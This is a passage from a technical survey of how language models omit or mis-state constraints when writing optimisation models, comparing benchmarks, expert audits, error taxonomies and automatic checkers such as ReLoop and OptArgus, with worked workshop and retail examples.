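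Constraint errors may be the most common errors in language models' formulations partly because an optimisation model has one objective but can have dozens of constraints. If a language model wrote each constraint correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all the constraints right in 90% of optimisation models with five constraints, 67% of those with 20, and 36% of those with 50. Accuracy in *ORThought* does fall with problem size, from 85% on the smallest problems to 43% on the largest, although larger problems are also harder in other ways. Dividing the number of constraint errors by the number of constraints would show whether constraints are harder to write than objectives or only more numerous.

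The division between missing and wrong also depends on the labeller. Liu and colleagues describe a common mistake in models that choose which warehouses to open. If yᵢ is 1 when warehouse i is open and 0 when it is closed, the correct constraint is

total shipments from warehouse i ≤ capacityᵢ × yᵢ.

Language models sometimes write the capacity limit without yᵢ, which lets a closed warehouse ship as much as an open one. In one test case, two closed warehouses supplied customers. Labellers could call this a wrong capacity limit, because the formula lacks a factor, or a missing constraint, because nothing in the model stops a closed warehouse from shipping. The mistake enlarges the feasible region just as an omission does, so the finding that wrong constraints outnumber missing ones may understate how many errors have the effect of an omission.

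### Counts on newer language models

*FrontierOR* tested 12 language models, the newest from August 2026, on 180 tasks that are much harder than those in the other benchmarks. A typical large instance has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints, and each language model has to write a complete program that finds a good solution within an hour.

Software agents labelled the errors, using the program, the task specification and the checker's messages. An operations research expert reviewed 50 cases and corrected mistakes in the labels to prepare the agents' instructions. The agents assigned each faulty program one main cause and any secondary causes the evidence supported. The five categories were constraint errors, flaws in the overall formulation, violations of the required input or output format, failed heuristic searches (searches that use rules of thumb rather than exact methods)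 and programming errors. The table gives constraint errors as a share of all labels, and the share of large test instances for which the program returned a feasible solution in time.

| Language model | Feasible solutions | Constraint errors | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | Below 32.0% | Programming errors |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 39.1% | Constraint errors |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | Below 34.6% | Programming errors |
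| Grok-4.20 | 21% | 34.8–45.7% | Constraint errors |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 17% | 34.8–45.7% | Constraint errors |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 9% | 34.8–45.7% | Constraint errors |

Claude Fable 5 performed best, and constraint errors were not its largest error category. This may partly be because it writes different programs, so it doesn't establish that the strongest language models have learned to write constraints. Almost all of LLaMA-4-Maverick's programs (151 of the 152 that the agents classified) pass a single model to a solver. Claude Fable 5 more often writes its own search procedures, and errors in that extra code can lower the share of its errors that involve constraints.

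The category can also include both errors that rule out valid solutions and errors that allow invalid ones. *FrontierOR* illustrates the category with a delivery-routing task in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote constraints that required each of two neighbouring stops to come before the other. These constraints ruled out valid routes, and the resulting plan cost 78% more than the reference. *FrontierOR* also lists omitted capacity limits among the typical errors, and these allow plans that exceed capacity.

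A separate case study describes another omission but does not give the agents' label for it. The task was to schedule power generators, with a limit on how much each could produce in the period when it started up. Qwen3.8-Max's program applied the limits between successive periods but not to the first period, when every generator starts from off. Its plan produced 166.88 units where the limit was 140.

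Some errors have the same effect as omitting a constraint but are classified differently. In a problem with uncertain data, DeepSeek-R1 added a variable that could absorb the entire penalty for risk and carried no penalty itself. The constraint imposing the risk penalty was still in the model but had no effect. *FrontierOR* classifies this as a flaw in the formulation.

In a separate test, *FrontierOR* gave five of the stronger language models the complete mathematical formulation along with the description for 50 tasks. The average share of feasible solutions fell slightly, from 48.7% to 46.4%. Claude Fable 5 improved from 62% to 68%, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from 42% to 31%. If omitted requirements were the main reason for infeasible answers, the average should have risen considerably. Many of the failures on these large tasks must therefore have arisen after the language model had the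 full list of constraints, for example in the search procedure or because time ran out.

Language models can also leave constraints out when they work from a complete formulation. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to build the benchmark, work that included writing reference programs from the extracted mathematics. Fifteen researchers reviewed the material and found that missing constraints in the solver code were among the main errors. Each task needed two or three rounds of correction on average.

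The agents' labels may also be less reliable for constraint errors than for other errors. Liu and colleagues tested two automatic checks on real errors made by language models. The checks found 67% and 79% of the constraint errors, compared with 89% and 94% of the errors in objectives. Those checks used a much weaker language model than those available in 2026, and detecting an error is a different task from naming its cause. Still, if *FrontierOR*'s agents also miss constraint errors more often than other errors, the shares it reports for constraint errors are too low.

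### Errors that execution does not reveal

If a program still runs with a constraint missing, the language model has little reason to look for a mistake. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences by dividing failures into two kinds. In a syntactic error, the code does not run or the solver finds the model infeasible. In a semantic error, the code runs and returns a value but misrepresents the problem, so the failure is silent.

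In one study, a language model wrote solver code for IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems, and then had three rounds to review and correct its work. Semantic errors were more common than syntactic ones at first. The reviews corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. As with OptiMUS, most of the errors that remained were ones that running the code does not reveal.

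The exact rates are uncertain because the sample may be small. The accuracies Zhou and colleagues report for IndustryOR are consistent with a version of only 42 problems, of which the language model failed on about 22 with simple prompting. If the review test used the same version, a few different answers would change the percentages considerably. Semantic errors also include wrong objectives and misunderstood assumptions, so the 21.4% is not the correction rate for omitted constraints alone.

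The definitions of syntactic and semantic errors do not make clear where an unbounded model belongs. The code runs, so the error does not look syntactic, but the solver returns no optimal value, so it does not meet the definition of a semantic error. Omitted constraints that make a model unbounded might therefore be counted in either group or in neither.

To correct semantic errors, Zhou and colleagues trained a second language model to score how well a piece of code fits the description. The system uses the score to decide whether to accept the first attempt or search for a better one. This method reached 64.3% accuracy on IndustryOR, compared with 47.6% for simple prompting.

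Most of the training examples, however, were labelled by their optimal value. Zhou and colleagues sampled many programs for each problem and treated a program as correct if its value differed from the reference by less than one part in a million. A program that omits a slack constraint can pass that test, and the scoring model would then learn from it as an example of a faithful formulation. Zhou and colleagues also added deliberately altered programs as examples of errors, which may partly offset this.

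### Changing one part of the problem at a time

Counting failures by cause requires someone to identify the cause of each failure afterwards. Chen and colleagues avoid this by changing the problem in a controlled way and measuring how accuracy changes. Their benchmark covers ten standard problem types, from production planning to delivery routes, and generates new instances of any size.

A program first generates the numbers, such as the distances between cities, and a solver computes the correct answer. A template then turns the numbers into a plain description, which a language model rewrites as a realistic business story. Finally, another language model and a set of fixed rules check that the story keeps the original objective, constraints and numbers. If the check fails, the system writes a new story.

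Chen and colleagues varied the wording, the objective and the constraints separately, and identified constraints as the main bottleneck when language models write optimisation models for a solver. This is stronger evidence that constraints themselves cause difficulty than a count of failures would be, because the researchers chose what to change before they saw any errors.

The result probably applies best to language models that already write working code. In an earlier part of the study, GPT-5.1's code ran in 83% of cases on city tours, 93% on inventory problems and almost 100% on knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable selection that fits a weight limit. Code from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ran in only 23% to 36% of cases, so writing working code was its more immediate obstacle. Additional training raised the small model's rate from 23% to almost 100% on knapsack problems,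 but only from 36% to 38% on inventory problems.

The controlled test still doesn't isolate omissions. A new constraint can lower accuracy because the language model leaves it out, writes it incorrectly, or makes a mistake elsewhere while trying to include it. Accuracy measured by matching the optimal value doesn't distinguish these cases, and it doesn't fall if the omitted constraint is slack.

### Omissions outside the counts

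Each failure count includes only answers that a benchmark has marked wrong. Optimal-value matching can mark a formulation as correct if the constraint it omits is slack, so nobody examines it for errors. *FrontierOR*'s checker is stricter, but the workshop model without its demand limit would still pass, because its plan for 20 tables respects the limit of 40. The counts therefore miss some omissions, and their size does not indicate how many.

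Faulty benchmarks cause the opposite problem, because a correct formulation can fail when the reference answer is wrong. *ORThought* corrected the annotations of 44 of the 269 problems in its version of NLP4LP and 23 of the 100 in IndustryOR. It also removed 17 IndustryOR problems that lacked information needed to write an optimisation model. Studies that used uncorrected versions may have blamed language models for some of these errors.

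Omissions of stated and implicit requirements are hard to count consistently. The descriptions in *FrontierOR* deliberately leave out common-sense conditions, such as the rule that physical quantities cannot be negative, when a reader could infer them from the business setting. A language model that omits such a condition has made a different mistake from one that ignores a sentence in the description. A user could prevent the first mistake by writing a fuller description, but not the second. *FrontierOR*'s error shares combine the two.

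A more informative count would record whether the formulation contains each required constraint and, separately, whether that constraint's numbers are right. The result would still depend on what counts as one constraint. In a 24-hour generator schedule, omitting only the first hour's startup limit keeps 23 of the 24 limits for each generator but makes one of the problem's rules incomplete.

In the workshop example, such a count can disagree with optimal-value matching. A formulation without the demand limit contains only four of the five constraints, but optimal-value matching accepts it because it returns the correct $2,600. A formulation that contains all five constraints but allows 110 hours of labour instead of 100 returns $2,700, so optimal-value matching rejects it.

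## An expert audit of 6,292 models written by language models

Li and colleagues had operations-research experts examine every output of thirteen language models, including those with the right optimal value. About one in eight of the outputs with the right value were defective. Failure counts miss these defects because they cover only answers that a benchmark has marked wrong.

### How the audit worked

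Such an audit needs problems with trustworthy reference formulations, which existing benchmarks don't always supply. *OptiMind* reports that low scores on three difficult benchmarks were partly due to the poor quality of the benchmarks, not just the ability of the language models. Li and colleagues therefore first certified problems from five public collections. They kept a problem only if its description was unambiguous, its reference answer was correct, and a complete formulation and program for it passed their checks. Six experts compared each problem's text, mathematics and code, and checked that the program still worked after small changes to the data.

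This left 484 problems. Li and colleagues gave all of them to each of the 13 language models, for a total of 6,292 outputs, each with a mathematical formulation and solver code. Nine of the language models are general-purpose, such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. The other four (LLMOPT, OptMATH, ORLM and SIRL) are small models that researchers trained specifically to write optimisation models.

The experts compared each output with the certified version and decided whether it was correct. If it wasn't, they recorded whether the errors were in the objective, variables, constraints or implementation (the translation from mathematics to code). To avoid counting a mistake twice, they used the implementation label only where the code departed from the formulation. For example, if a formulation omitted a labour limit and the code matched the formulation, the output received a constraint label but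 no implementation label.

### A catalogue of 83 errors

Li and colleagues also listed 18 specific types of error in objectives, 18 in variables, 31 in constraints and 16 in implementation. Seven of the constraint types consist of leaving a constraint out.

Four of these seven concern the basic structure of a problem. A formulation may lack the balance that links one month's stock to the next, so that stock appears from nowhere. It may lack a capacity limit, or the requirement to serve every customer. It may require pairs of flights to be compatible in time but not to form a proper sequence, so that one crew has two next flights. Or it may lack the conditions fixing where a plan starts and ends.

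Start and end conditions can determine the whole plan. Suppose a factory must supply 100 units a month for three months at a production cost of $5 a unit. It has 20 units in stock and must finish with at least 50, so it has to make 330 units, which cost $1,650. Without the closing requirement, the solver runs the stock down to zero and the cost falls to $1,400. Without the condition that fixes opening stock at 20, the solver sets it to 350 units, so the factory makes nothing and the cost is zero.

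The other three types cover requirements that people in the field take for granted. One is the default business rule, such as minimum rest between a crew's shifts or a delivery vehicle's return to its depot. Without the return trip, a delivery to a customer 50 kilometres away appears to take 50 kilometres of driving instead of 100. Another is an object that an action requires. If loading an order requires a loading bay but no constraint links the two, the plan can include orders loaded without one. The last is the set of permitted actions. Automated vehicles in a warehouse may be restricted to certain tracks, and if the model allows travel between any two points, the solution can include shortcuts that don't exist.

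Li and colleagues file many other omissions outside the constraint family.

| Missing condition | Possible result | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments cannot be negative | Negative shipments offset real ones | Variables |
| The number of warehouses opened must be whole | The plan opens 0.4 of a warehouse | Variables |
| Nobody works more than 40 hours a week | Unrealistic workloads | Variables |
| Only open warehouses can ship | A closed warehouse supplies customers | Variables |
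| A schedule ends no earlier than its last job | A reported finishing time of zero | Objective |
| The code applies capacity limits in every period | Only one period has limits | Implementation |

The last row describes a missing loop in the program. If ten factories each have a capacity limit in each of twelve months, the formulation has 120 limits. A program that loops over the factories but not over the months passes only ten of the 120 to the solver.

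The same missing equation can belong to three different families of error. Li and colleagues use the balance between one period's stock and the next as an example in each. Omitting it is a variable error if the formulation treats the stock level as something the planner can choose freely, a constraint error if the formulation simply lacks the balance, and an implementation error if the formulation contains the balance but the code does not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between neighbouring types can be ambiguous.

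A count of constraint errors therefore excludes many omissions, including missing sign and whole-number conditions. It also contains errors that are not omissions, such as reversed inequalities and overly strict limits.

### What the experts found

The experts judged 2,084 of the 6,292 outputs (33%) faulty. They found variable errors in 1,126 outputs, implementation errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. Some outputs had more than one kind of error, so these figures add up to more than 2,084. An output with five missing constraints counts only once in the constraint total.

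Variable errors were thus about twice as common as constraint errors, although constraints came first in several earlier counts. Part of the difference may come from how Li and colleagues classify missing ranges, signs and whole-number conditions, but the experts labelled these outputs only by family, so the size of that effect cannot be determined. Assigning all 83 types would have cost much more and been less reliable, since several errors in one output can interact.

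One weak language model, Qwen3-4b, accounts for 397 of the 675 outputs with implementation errors. Without its outputs, constraint errors (531) are almost twice as common as implementation errors (278).

The four specialised language models made constraint errors in 18% of their outputs, compared with 5% for the nine general-purpose ones. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since ORLM made constraint errors in 33.7% of its outputs and the similarly sized general-purpose Qwen3-8b in 3.9%. But the specialised models were built on older base models, so the comparison doesn't show that their training caused the errors.

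### Why the right value is weak evidence

Many optimisation models can have the same optimal value. Omitting a constraint enlarges the feasible region, but the optimal value stays the same if no decision in the larger region is better than the best decision in the correct one. In a linear model, this is always true if the omitted constraint was slack, as with the workshop's demand limit. In other cases it depends on the data.

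In the example of Joe's van workshop, a formulation that lacks the whole-number condition passes with 280 hours of labour, because the best plan happens to consist of whole vans, but fails with 278. A company may rerun the same model every week with new figures, and a match on one set doesn't show that the model will be right on the next.

A formulation can also pass with a weakened constraint, such as Li and colleagues' example of "exactly two" becoming "at most two". If a company must use exactly two suppliers and the cheapest plan uses two anyway, the values match. If one supplier later becomes cheaper for everything, the faulty formulation drops the other. A cost omitted from the objective can also go unnoticed if it is zero in the test data.

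For some problems, optimal-value matching can hardly detect errors. *ORGEval* (2025) describes problems that ask only whether a feasible plan exists. Their objective is a constant, such as zero, so a formulation with weakened constraints returns the same value as the correct one. Infeasible problems raise a similar difficulty. In one example, a car factory must make at least 20 sedans but has capacity for no more than ten. The correct model is infeasible, and so is a version with a mistake in a constraint.

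The test can also reject correct formulations. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) gives the example of an objective converted to another currency, which changes the optimal value but not the best decision. Entering all the workshop's profits in cents would have the same effect. *SOVER* (2026) concludes that comparing optimal values leads to both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

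### How often a right value hid a defect

Across the thirteen language models, a total of 4,788 outputs reached the certified optimal value, and the experts found defects in 580 of them (12%). The defect rate varied widely between language models, as these eight examples show.

| Language model | Right value | Fully correct | Defective share of right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
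| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
| OptMATH | 83.1% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| ORLM | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 70.9% | 53.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4b | 15.7% | 13.4% | 14.5% |

SIRL ranks first of the thirteen by optimal-value matching but seventh by the share of fully correct outputs, while MiniMax-M2.5 rises from eighth to fourth. A company that chose a language model by its benchmark score could easily pick one that makes more mistakes than a lower-scoring one.

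The comparison between SIRL and OptMATH is especially clear because both build on a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. SIRL reached the right value on 35 more problems than OptMATH but was fully correct on only four more.

SIRL's training may explain this. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), which introduced SIRL, describes a reward based on comparing the optimal value from the language model's answer with the known optimal value. This comparison would not penalise a formulation that omits a slack constraint but still reaches the right value. The audit can't confirm this explanation because it did not test SIRL before and after training.

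A system that matches more optimal values can also produce better formulations. Zhou and colleagues compared their system's formulations of 100 linear problems with reference formulations, using a measure of structural difference and human review. The system outperformed the strongest specialised language model on both, and on optimal value.

All 1,504 outputs in the audit with the wrong value were faulty, so value matching would have rejected no correct formulation. But it would have accepted 580 of the 2,084 faulty outputs, or 28%.

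The 580 include defects of every kind, not only omissions. Some may be fairly harmless, since the catalogue also lists redundant variables and failures to distinguish between identical machines, which mainly slow the solver down. The 12% is therefore not the rate at which omitted constraints pass the test. To measure that rate, researchers would have to isolate omissions, for instance by deleting constraints on purpose.

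### Easy problems and missing language models

Most of the 484 problems are simple. Almost half (229) come from MamoEasyLP, a collection of easy linear problems, and only ten come from the industrial benchmark IndustryOR. Li and colleagues kept only problems with unambiguous descriptions, which probably removed some where a language model has to guess an unstated requirement.

A separate part of their study shows how narrow the collection of 484 problems is. They tried to insert each of the 83 error types into correct formulations, one error at a time, aiming for 30 cases per type. They built 1,266 cases but found no suitable problem for 25 of the types, 13 of which were constraint types. A language model can omit a requirement only if the problem has it, and a problem that covers a single month, for example, needs no balance between months.

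Li and colleagues left out stronger language models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because these would have made too few errors on such easy problems. They expected these models to fail on harder problems, such as those in MIPLIB-NL. According to *OptSkills* (2026), MIPLIB-NL has 223 problems based on real optimisation models, with between a thousand and a million variables and constraints. Having experts certify and label outputs for problems of that size would be far more expensive.

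In *ModelEquivBench*, Zhu and Xu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Qwen3.5 model, on a different set of problems. There were 173 problems, each described in two ways. They compared the resulting optimisation models with reference models, separately checking the feasible region, the ranking of decisions, the optimal value and the set of best decisions. They reported a difference only when they could prove it.

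GPT-5.4 produced a usable optimisation model in 334 of 346 attempts, and 49 of these differed from the reference. The optimal value differed in 42 of the 49, which could reflect a serious mistake or only a change of units. The corresponding totals for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 were 35 of 156 and 25 of 196.

Zhu and Xu found no case in which strict value matching accepted a model they had proved different. Their method could detect only some omissions, so this result is compatible with the 580 defective outputs in the expert audit. They established whether the feasible regions agreed for 114 of GPT-5.4's 334 usable models, and found 108 equal and six different. They could prove a difference only in models with at most seven variables and no yes-or-no variables. A missing constraint in a larger model would usually have counted as undecided rather than as an error.

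### An automatic auditor

Experts can't review every optimisation model that a company generates, and new problems have no reference value to check the results against. Li and colleagues therefore built OptArgus, a system of language-model agents that checks a formulation and its code against the problem description without one. A coordinating agent chooses which of four specialist agents to run, one for each family of errors. A final stage removes duplicate and weakly supported findings, and the system reports nothing if none remain.

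Li and colleagues also gave the same catalogue and materials to a single agent that did the whole audit in one pass. Both systems used DeepSeek-V3.2. On the 484 correct formulations, OptArgus raised no false alarm in 85% of cases, compared with 48% for the single agent. When Li and colleagues planted an error, OptArgus identified the right family in its first finding in 77% of cases but the exact type in only 40%, compared with 72% and 34% for the single agent.

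On the 6,292 natural outputs, OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.579 for constraint errors, and the single agent had 0.504. F1 combines the share of a system's warnings that are correct with the share of errors it finds. If both shares were 0.579, OptArgus would find about 331 of the 571 outputs with constraint errors and wrongly flag about 240 others. It scored lower, 0.495, on variable errors, which include missing sign, range and whole-number conditions.

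OptArgus's advantage on constraint errors also depends on the underlying language model. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus scored 0.525 and the single agent 0.519, so dividing the work among specialists made almost no difference.

The final filtering stage seems to discard some real constraint errors. Without it, the score for constraint errors with DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.579 to 0.613, but the share of correct formulations that raised no false alarm fell from 85% to 64%. A hospital checking one staffing model before using it might accept the extra false alarms because an expert can review each warning, which would be harder for a company that generates thousands of models.

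## Retail planning programs that run but solve the wrong problem

The expert audit mostly used simple problems with few constraints to omit. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on retail planning problems with many interacting rules about stock, shelf life and capacity. One language model's programs returned a feasible solution for 91.1% of the problems but the correct cost for 0.5%. The ReLoop system looks for missing constraints without a reference answer by changing a number in the data and solving the model again.

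### A year of planning for five warehouses

The collection, RetailOpt-190, has 38 scenarios, each in five versions. The first version uses the original data, and the other four vary demand and storage capacity by up to 15%. Some scenarios add minimum orders, fixed pack sizes, transfers between warehouses, spending limits or customer returns.

In one scenario, a retailer supplies three products through five warehouses for 52 weeks. The basic product costs $10 to buy and $1 a week to store, and it keeps for ten weeks. Customers do not wait, so each unit of unmet demand costs $50. Weekly demand rises from about 300 units to 1,300 at the seasonal peaks. The retailer can buy at most 800 units a week, so it must build up stock before each peak, but not so early that the goods expire.

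The reference formulation tracks stock by its remaining life. For one product at one warehouse, write I(t, k) for the units in stock at the start of week t with k weeks of life left, and y(t, k) for the sales from those units. A fresh unit has S weeks of life. The main rules, besides the ban on negative quantities, are:

- I(t, S) = units arriving in week t
- I(t + 1, k) = I(t, k + 1) − y(t, k + 1) (unsold stock ages by a week)
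- y(t, k) ≤ I(t, k) (sales cannot exceed stock)
- I(1, k) = 0 for every k below S (the retailer starts with no old stock)

The last rule, the starting condition, is easy to forget. The ageing rule derives week 2's old stock from week 1's stock, but only the starting condition determines week 1's old stock. If a program omits it, the solver can add old stock in week 1 at no cost. Lian and colleagues deliberately leave boundary conditions out of their prompts, so the language model has to supply this one.

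They write that the total cost then falls to almost zero. That seems too strong for this scenario, because the invented stock ages too. The longest-lasting invented units of the basic product have nine weeks left, so they can meet demand only in the first nine weeks. Each costs at most $8 to store, compared with $10 to buy a real one. Buying enough stock to meet the year's demand for all three products costs about $930,000, and invented stock can replace at most about 9% of those purchases. This makes the omission harder to notice, because a retailer would question an annual cost of zero but might well accept one that is several per cent too low.

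Omitting the rule that sales cannot exceed stock has an even smaller effect. In every week but the last, the ageing rule and the ban on negative stock already prevent the program from selling goods it doesn't have, so the solver can meet demand with nonexistent goods only in week 52.

Some omissions do not affect the cost. The products in this scenario need no labour, and the best plan fills only about half of the cold storage. A program without the labour and storage limits would therefore still pass optimal-value matching.

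One common mistake in these problems is getting the direction of product substitution wrong, rather than omitting a constraint. The retailer can use the premium product to meet demand for the basic one, but not the reverse. In pilot tests of four leading language models, about 35% of attempts made this mistake.

### Programs that run and programs that are right

Lian and colleagues count a program as correct if its cost is within 0.01% of the reference, with a looser tolerance for scenarios with minimum orders or pack sizes. They count a feasible solution with the wrong cost as a silent failure. The table compares an ordinary prompt with the full ReLoop system.

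| Language model | Feasible, ordinary prompt | Correct, ordinary prompt | Feasible, ReLoop | Correct, ReLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% | 100.0% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| OptMATH | 2.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| SIRL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 173 programs that returned a feasible solution, and one of them was correct. Allowing a tolerance of 1% raises its score only to 3.7%, so small numerical differences don't explain the gap. The last three language models in the table are much smaller, and their programs typically planned for a single week or a single product.

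Vague prompts can't explain all of these failures. The prompt that Lian and colleagues print for the 52-week scenario includes the equations for ageing, waste and sales and an instruction for the language model to implement them exactly, even though they say that their prompts exclude constraint equations.

The scores still call for some caution because the five versions of each scenario share the same structure, which makes the benchmark closer to 38 independent problems than to 190. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55% of the basic stock problems but none in three of the eight groups: scarce resources, extreme shortages, and minimum orders or pack sizes. Some of these failures may come from differing conventions rather than serious errors. For example, the reference measures storage before the week's sales. A program that measured it afterwards would get a different cost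 whenever storage was scarce, although a warehouse manager might find either reading reasonable.

ReLoop also made failures less visible. With the ordinary prompt, 53 of Claude Opus 4.6's programs returned no feasible solution. With ReLoop, every program returned one, but only 16 more were correct, so the number of silent failures, in which the user receives a wrong plan without an error message, rose from 94 to 131.

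### Shrinking a limit to see whether it matters

If a model contains a capacity limit, cutting that capacity almost to zero should usually make the best plan much worse. If the limit is missing, the cut changes nothing. ReLoop's test for missing constraints uses this idea:

1. A language model reads the problem description and lists up to ten constraints that the program should contain, with the numbers that belong to each.
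2. The system changes one of these numbers drastically. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a demand by 100, and most other numbers by 0.01.
3. It solves the model again. If the model becomes infeasible, the constraint is present and the program passes.
4. Otherwise, it calculates the relative change in the optimal value. A change of less than 5% produces a warning that the constraint is probably missing, and a change of 30% or more counts as a pass.
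5. A change between 5% and 30% counts as uncertain. The system records it but does not ask for a repair.

After a warning, the language model tries to repair the program in up to three rounds. A similar set of tests checks for missing costs and revenues in the objective.

The workshop that makes tables and chairs illustrates the test. With 80 boards of wood and a demand limit of 40 tables, its correct model has a maximum profit of $2,600.

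| Model | Number changed | Profit before | Profit after | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Wood, 80 to 0.08 | $2,600 | $3.20 | 99.9% | Pass |
| Complete | Table demand, 40 to 0.04 | $2,600 | $2,400.40 | 7.7% | Uncertain |
| No wood limit | Wood, 80 to 0.08 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 0% | Warning |
| No demand limit | Table demand, 40 to 0.04 | $2,600 | $2,600 | 0% | Warning |

The last row shows an advantage over optimal-value matching, which would accept the model without a demand limit. The test detects the omission because a drastic cut would make the limit bind if the model contained it.

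But the test works by changing a number in the data, and the rule that the retailer starts with no old stock has no such number for ReLoop to shrink. Cutting the purchasing limit would not reveal the omission either. The invented stock runs out after nine weeks, so the cost would still rise sharply and the defective program would pass.

The test also depends on the list of expected constraints. In ReLoop, the same language model writes both the program and the list, so it can omit the same requirement from both. Lian and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave checks by a different language model to future work.

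### How much the test contributed

ReLoop combines three measures. The first is a structured prompt that tells the language model to understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and then check that nothing is missing. The second repairs programs that crash or return no solution, using the list of conflicting constraints when a model is infeasible. The third is the set of tests that change numbers. Lian and colleagues tested ReLoop on their retail problems and on 203 problems from Mamo ComplexLP, adding the measures one at a time. The table gives the share of correct answers.

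| Measures in use | Claude, retail | DeepSeek, retail | Claude, Mamo | DeepSeek, Mamo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 22.6% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| Structured prompt | 31.1% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Also repair of failed runs | 31.1% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| Also tests that change numbers | 31.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

The structured prompt produced all of Claude Opus 4.6's gain on the retail problems, from 22.6% to 31.1%. The tests for missing constraints and costs added no correct answers for either language model at this tolerance, and one for DeepSeek-V3.2 at a tolerance of 1%.

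The tests helped more on the Mamo problems. They corrected 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and made two correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 4.4 of the total 9.4 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V3.2 they corrected four and made none wrong. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of error. Programs for the simpler Mamo problems tend to lack a single constraint or cost, which the tests can find. Those for the retail problems more often divide up the whole problem wrongly, and their results can still change plausibly when a capacity shrinks.

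A safeguard in the repair stage may also have limited the gains. ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%, to protect programs that were already correct. In the workshop example, restoring the missing wood limit lowers the reported profit from $3,000 to $2,600, a change of 13%. Applied as described, the safeguard would undo this correct repair.

On IndustryOR, the complete system raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 66% to 68% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 50% to 62%. Lian and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to repairing programs that failed to run. But the system lowered OptMATH's score on the Mamo problems from 56.2% to 31.0%, because the structured prompt conflicted with the format OptMATH had learned in training.

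### Spare capacity and false alarms

Shrinking a limit can also have little effect on profit in a correct model. Suppose a table earns $32 instead of $40. The workshop's best plan is still 20 tables and 60 chairs, for $2,440. If the demand limit falls to 0.04 tables, the workshop makes almost 80 chairs instead and earns about $2,400, only 1.6% less. ReLoop would therefore warn that the demand limit is missing, although the model contains it. The same false alarm occurs at any table profit between $30 and about $36.

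Lowering the 5% threshold does not solve the problem. If a table earns $25, the best plan has no tables, and shrinking the demand limit changes nothing.

Li and Hai prove that no threshold makes this kind of test both useful and free of false alarms. Their example amounts to a supplier with capacity for at least 1,000 units that must deliver one unit at the lowest cost. Cutting the capacity to a thousandth still leaves enough to deliver that unit, so the cost doesn't change. Any threshold above zero therefore flags this correct model, and a threshold of zero never flags anything.

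In the 52-week retail scenario, too, cutting the labour limit to a thousandth of its value has no effect, because the products use no labour. If the language model lists labour among the expected constraints, a fully correct program still receives a warning.

To see how common such cases are, Li and Hai reimplemented ReLoop's tests and ran them on 326 correct models from NL4OPT. The tests flagged 54.9% of the models. ReLoop has to work out where each number enters a model, but the reimplementation was given an exact record, so faulty matching of numbers to constraints doesn't explain the result.

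A rate this high can arise even when each test is reliable, because one warning is enough to flag a model. If a problem had ten tests and each independently gave a false alarm 8% of the time, about 57% of correct models would be flagged.

Spare capacity also causes false alarms in models with yes-or-no decisions. Li and Hai describe a bakery chain that can operate up to three depots. The cheapest plan operates two and costs $2,760 a week. Cutting the closed depot's capacity does not change that cost, so the test flagged the depot's capacity limit as missing, even though the model was correct.

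This objection still applies even though ReLoop takes no action on changes between 5% and 30%. That rule avoids some unnecessary repairs, such as one to the original workshop's demand limit, but the 54.9% figure counts changes below 5%, which do trigger repairs.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the warnings are used. Li and Hai had a small language model write eight formulations for each of 644 easy Mamo problems and chose the most common optimal value, which was correct for 43.6% of the problems. When they discarded the formulations that the tests flagged before choosing, accuracy fell to 29.8%, because many of the discarded formulations were correct. With a stronger language model, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 83.1%.

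ReLoop keeps a flagged program and asks for a cautious repair, which is less destructive than rejecting it. The repairs corrected 11 answers and spoiled two, which suggests that the warnings can be worth checking but are not enough evidence to reject a model. A company that sent every warning to an expert should expect many reviews of correct models, at least on problems like those in NL4OPT. The false-alarm rate on the retail problems is unknown.

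### Checking the direction of the response

A test can also check whether the optimal value moves in the right direction, rather than by how much. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) applies this idea to programs that plan a vendor's deliveries to a retailer. The vendor's program and a fixed, hand-written retailer program exchange proposed order quantities over many rounds, and the system checks whether the vendor's program responds sensibly to the retailer's proposals.

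In one scenario, a vendor's warehouses receive 25 units of each product every week. Making a unit costs between $0.15 and $0.25, shipping it costs $0.10, and storing it costs $0.20 a week. The language model added a separate decision about how much to produce, although the weekly deliveries already supplied the goods. The solver set this production to zero and shipped the delivered units without paying to make them. The code included the capacity limits and production cost, so inspecting it revealed nothing clearly wrong.

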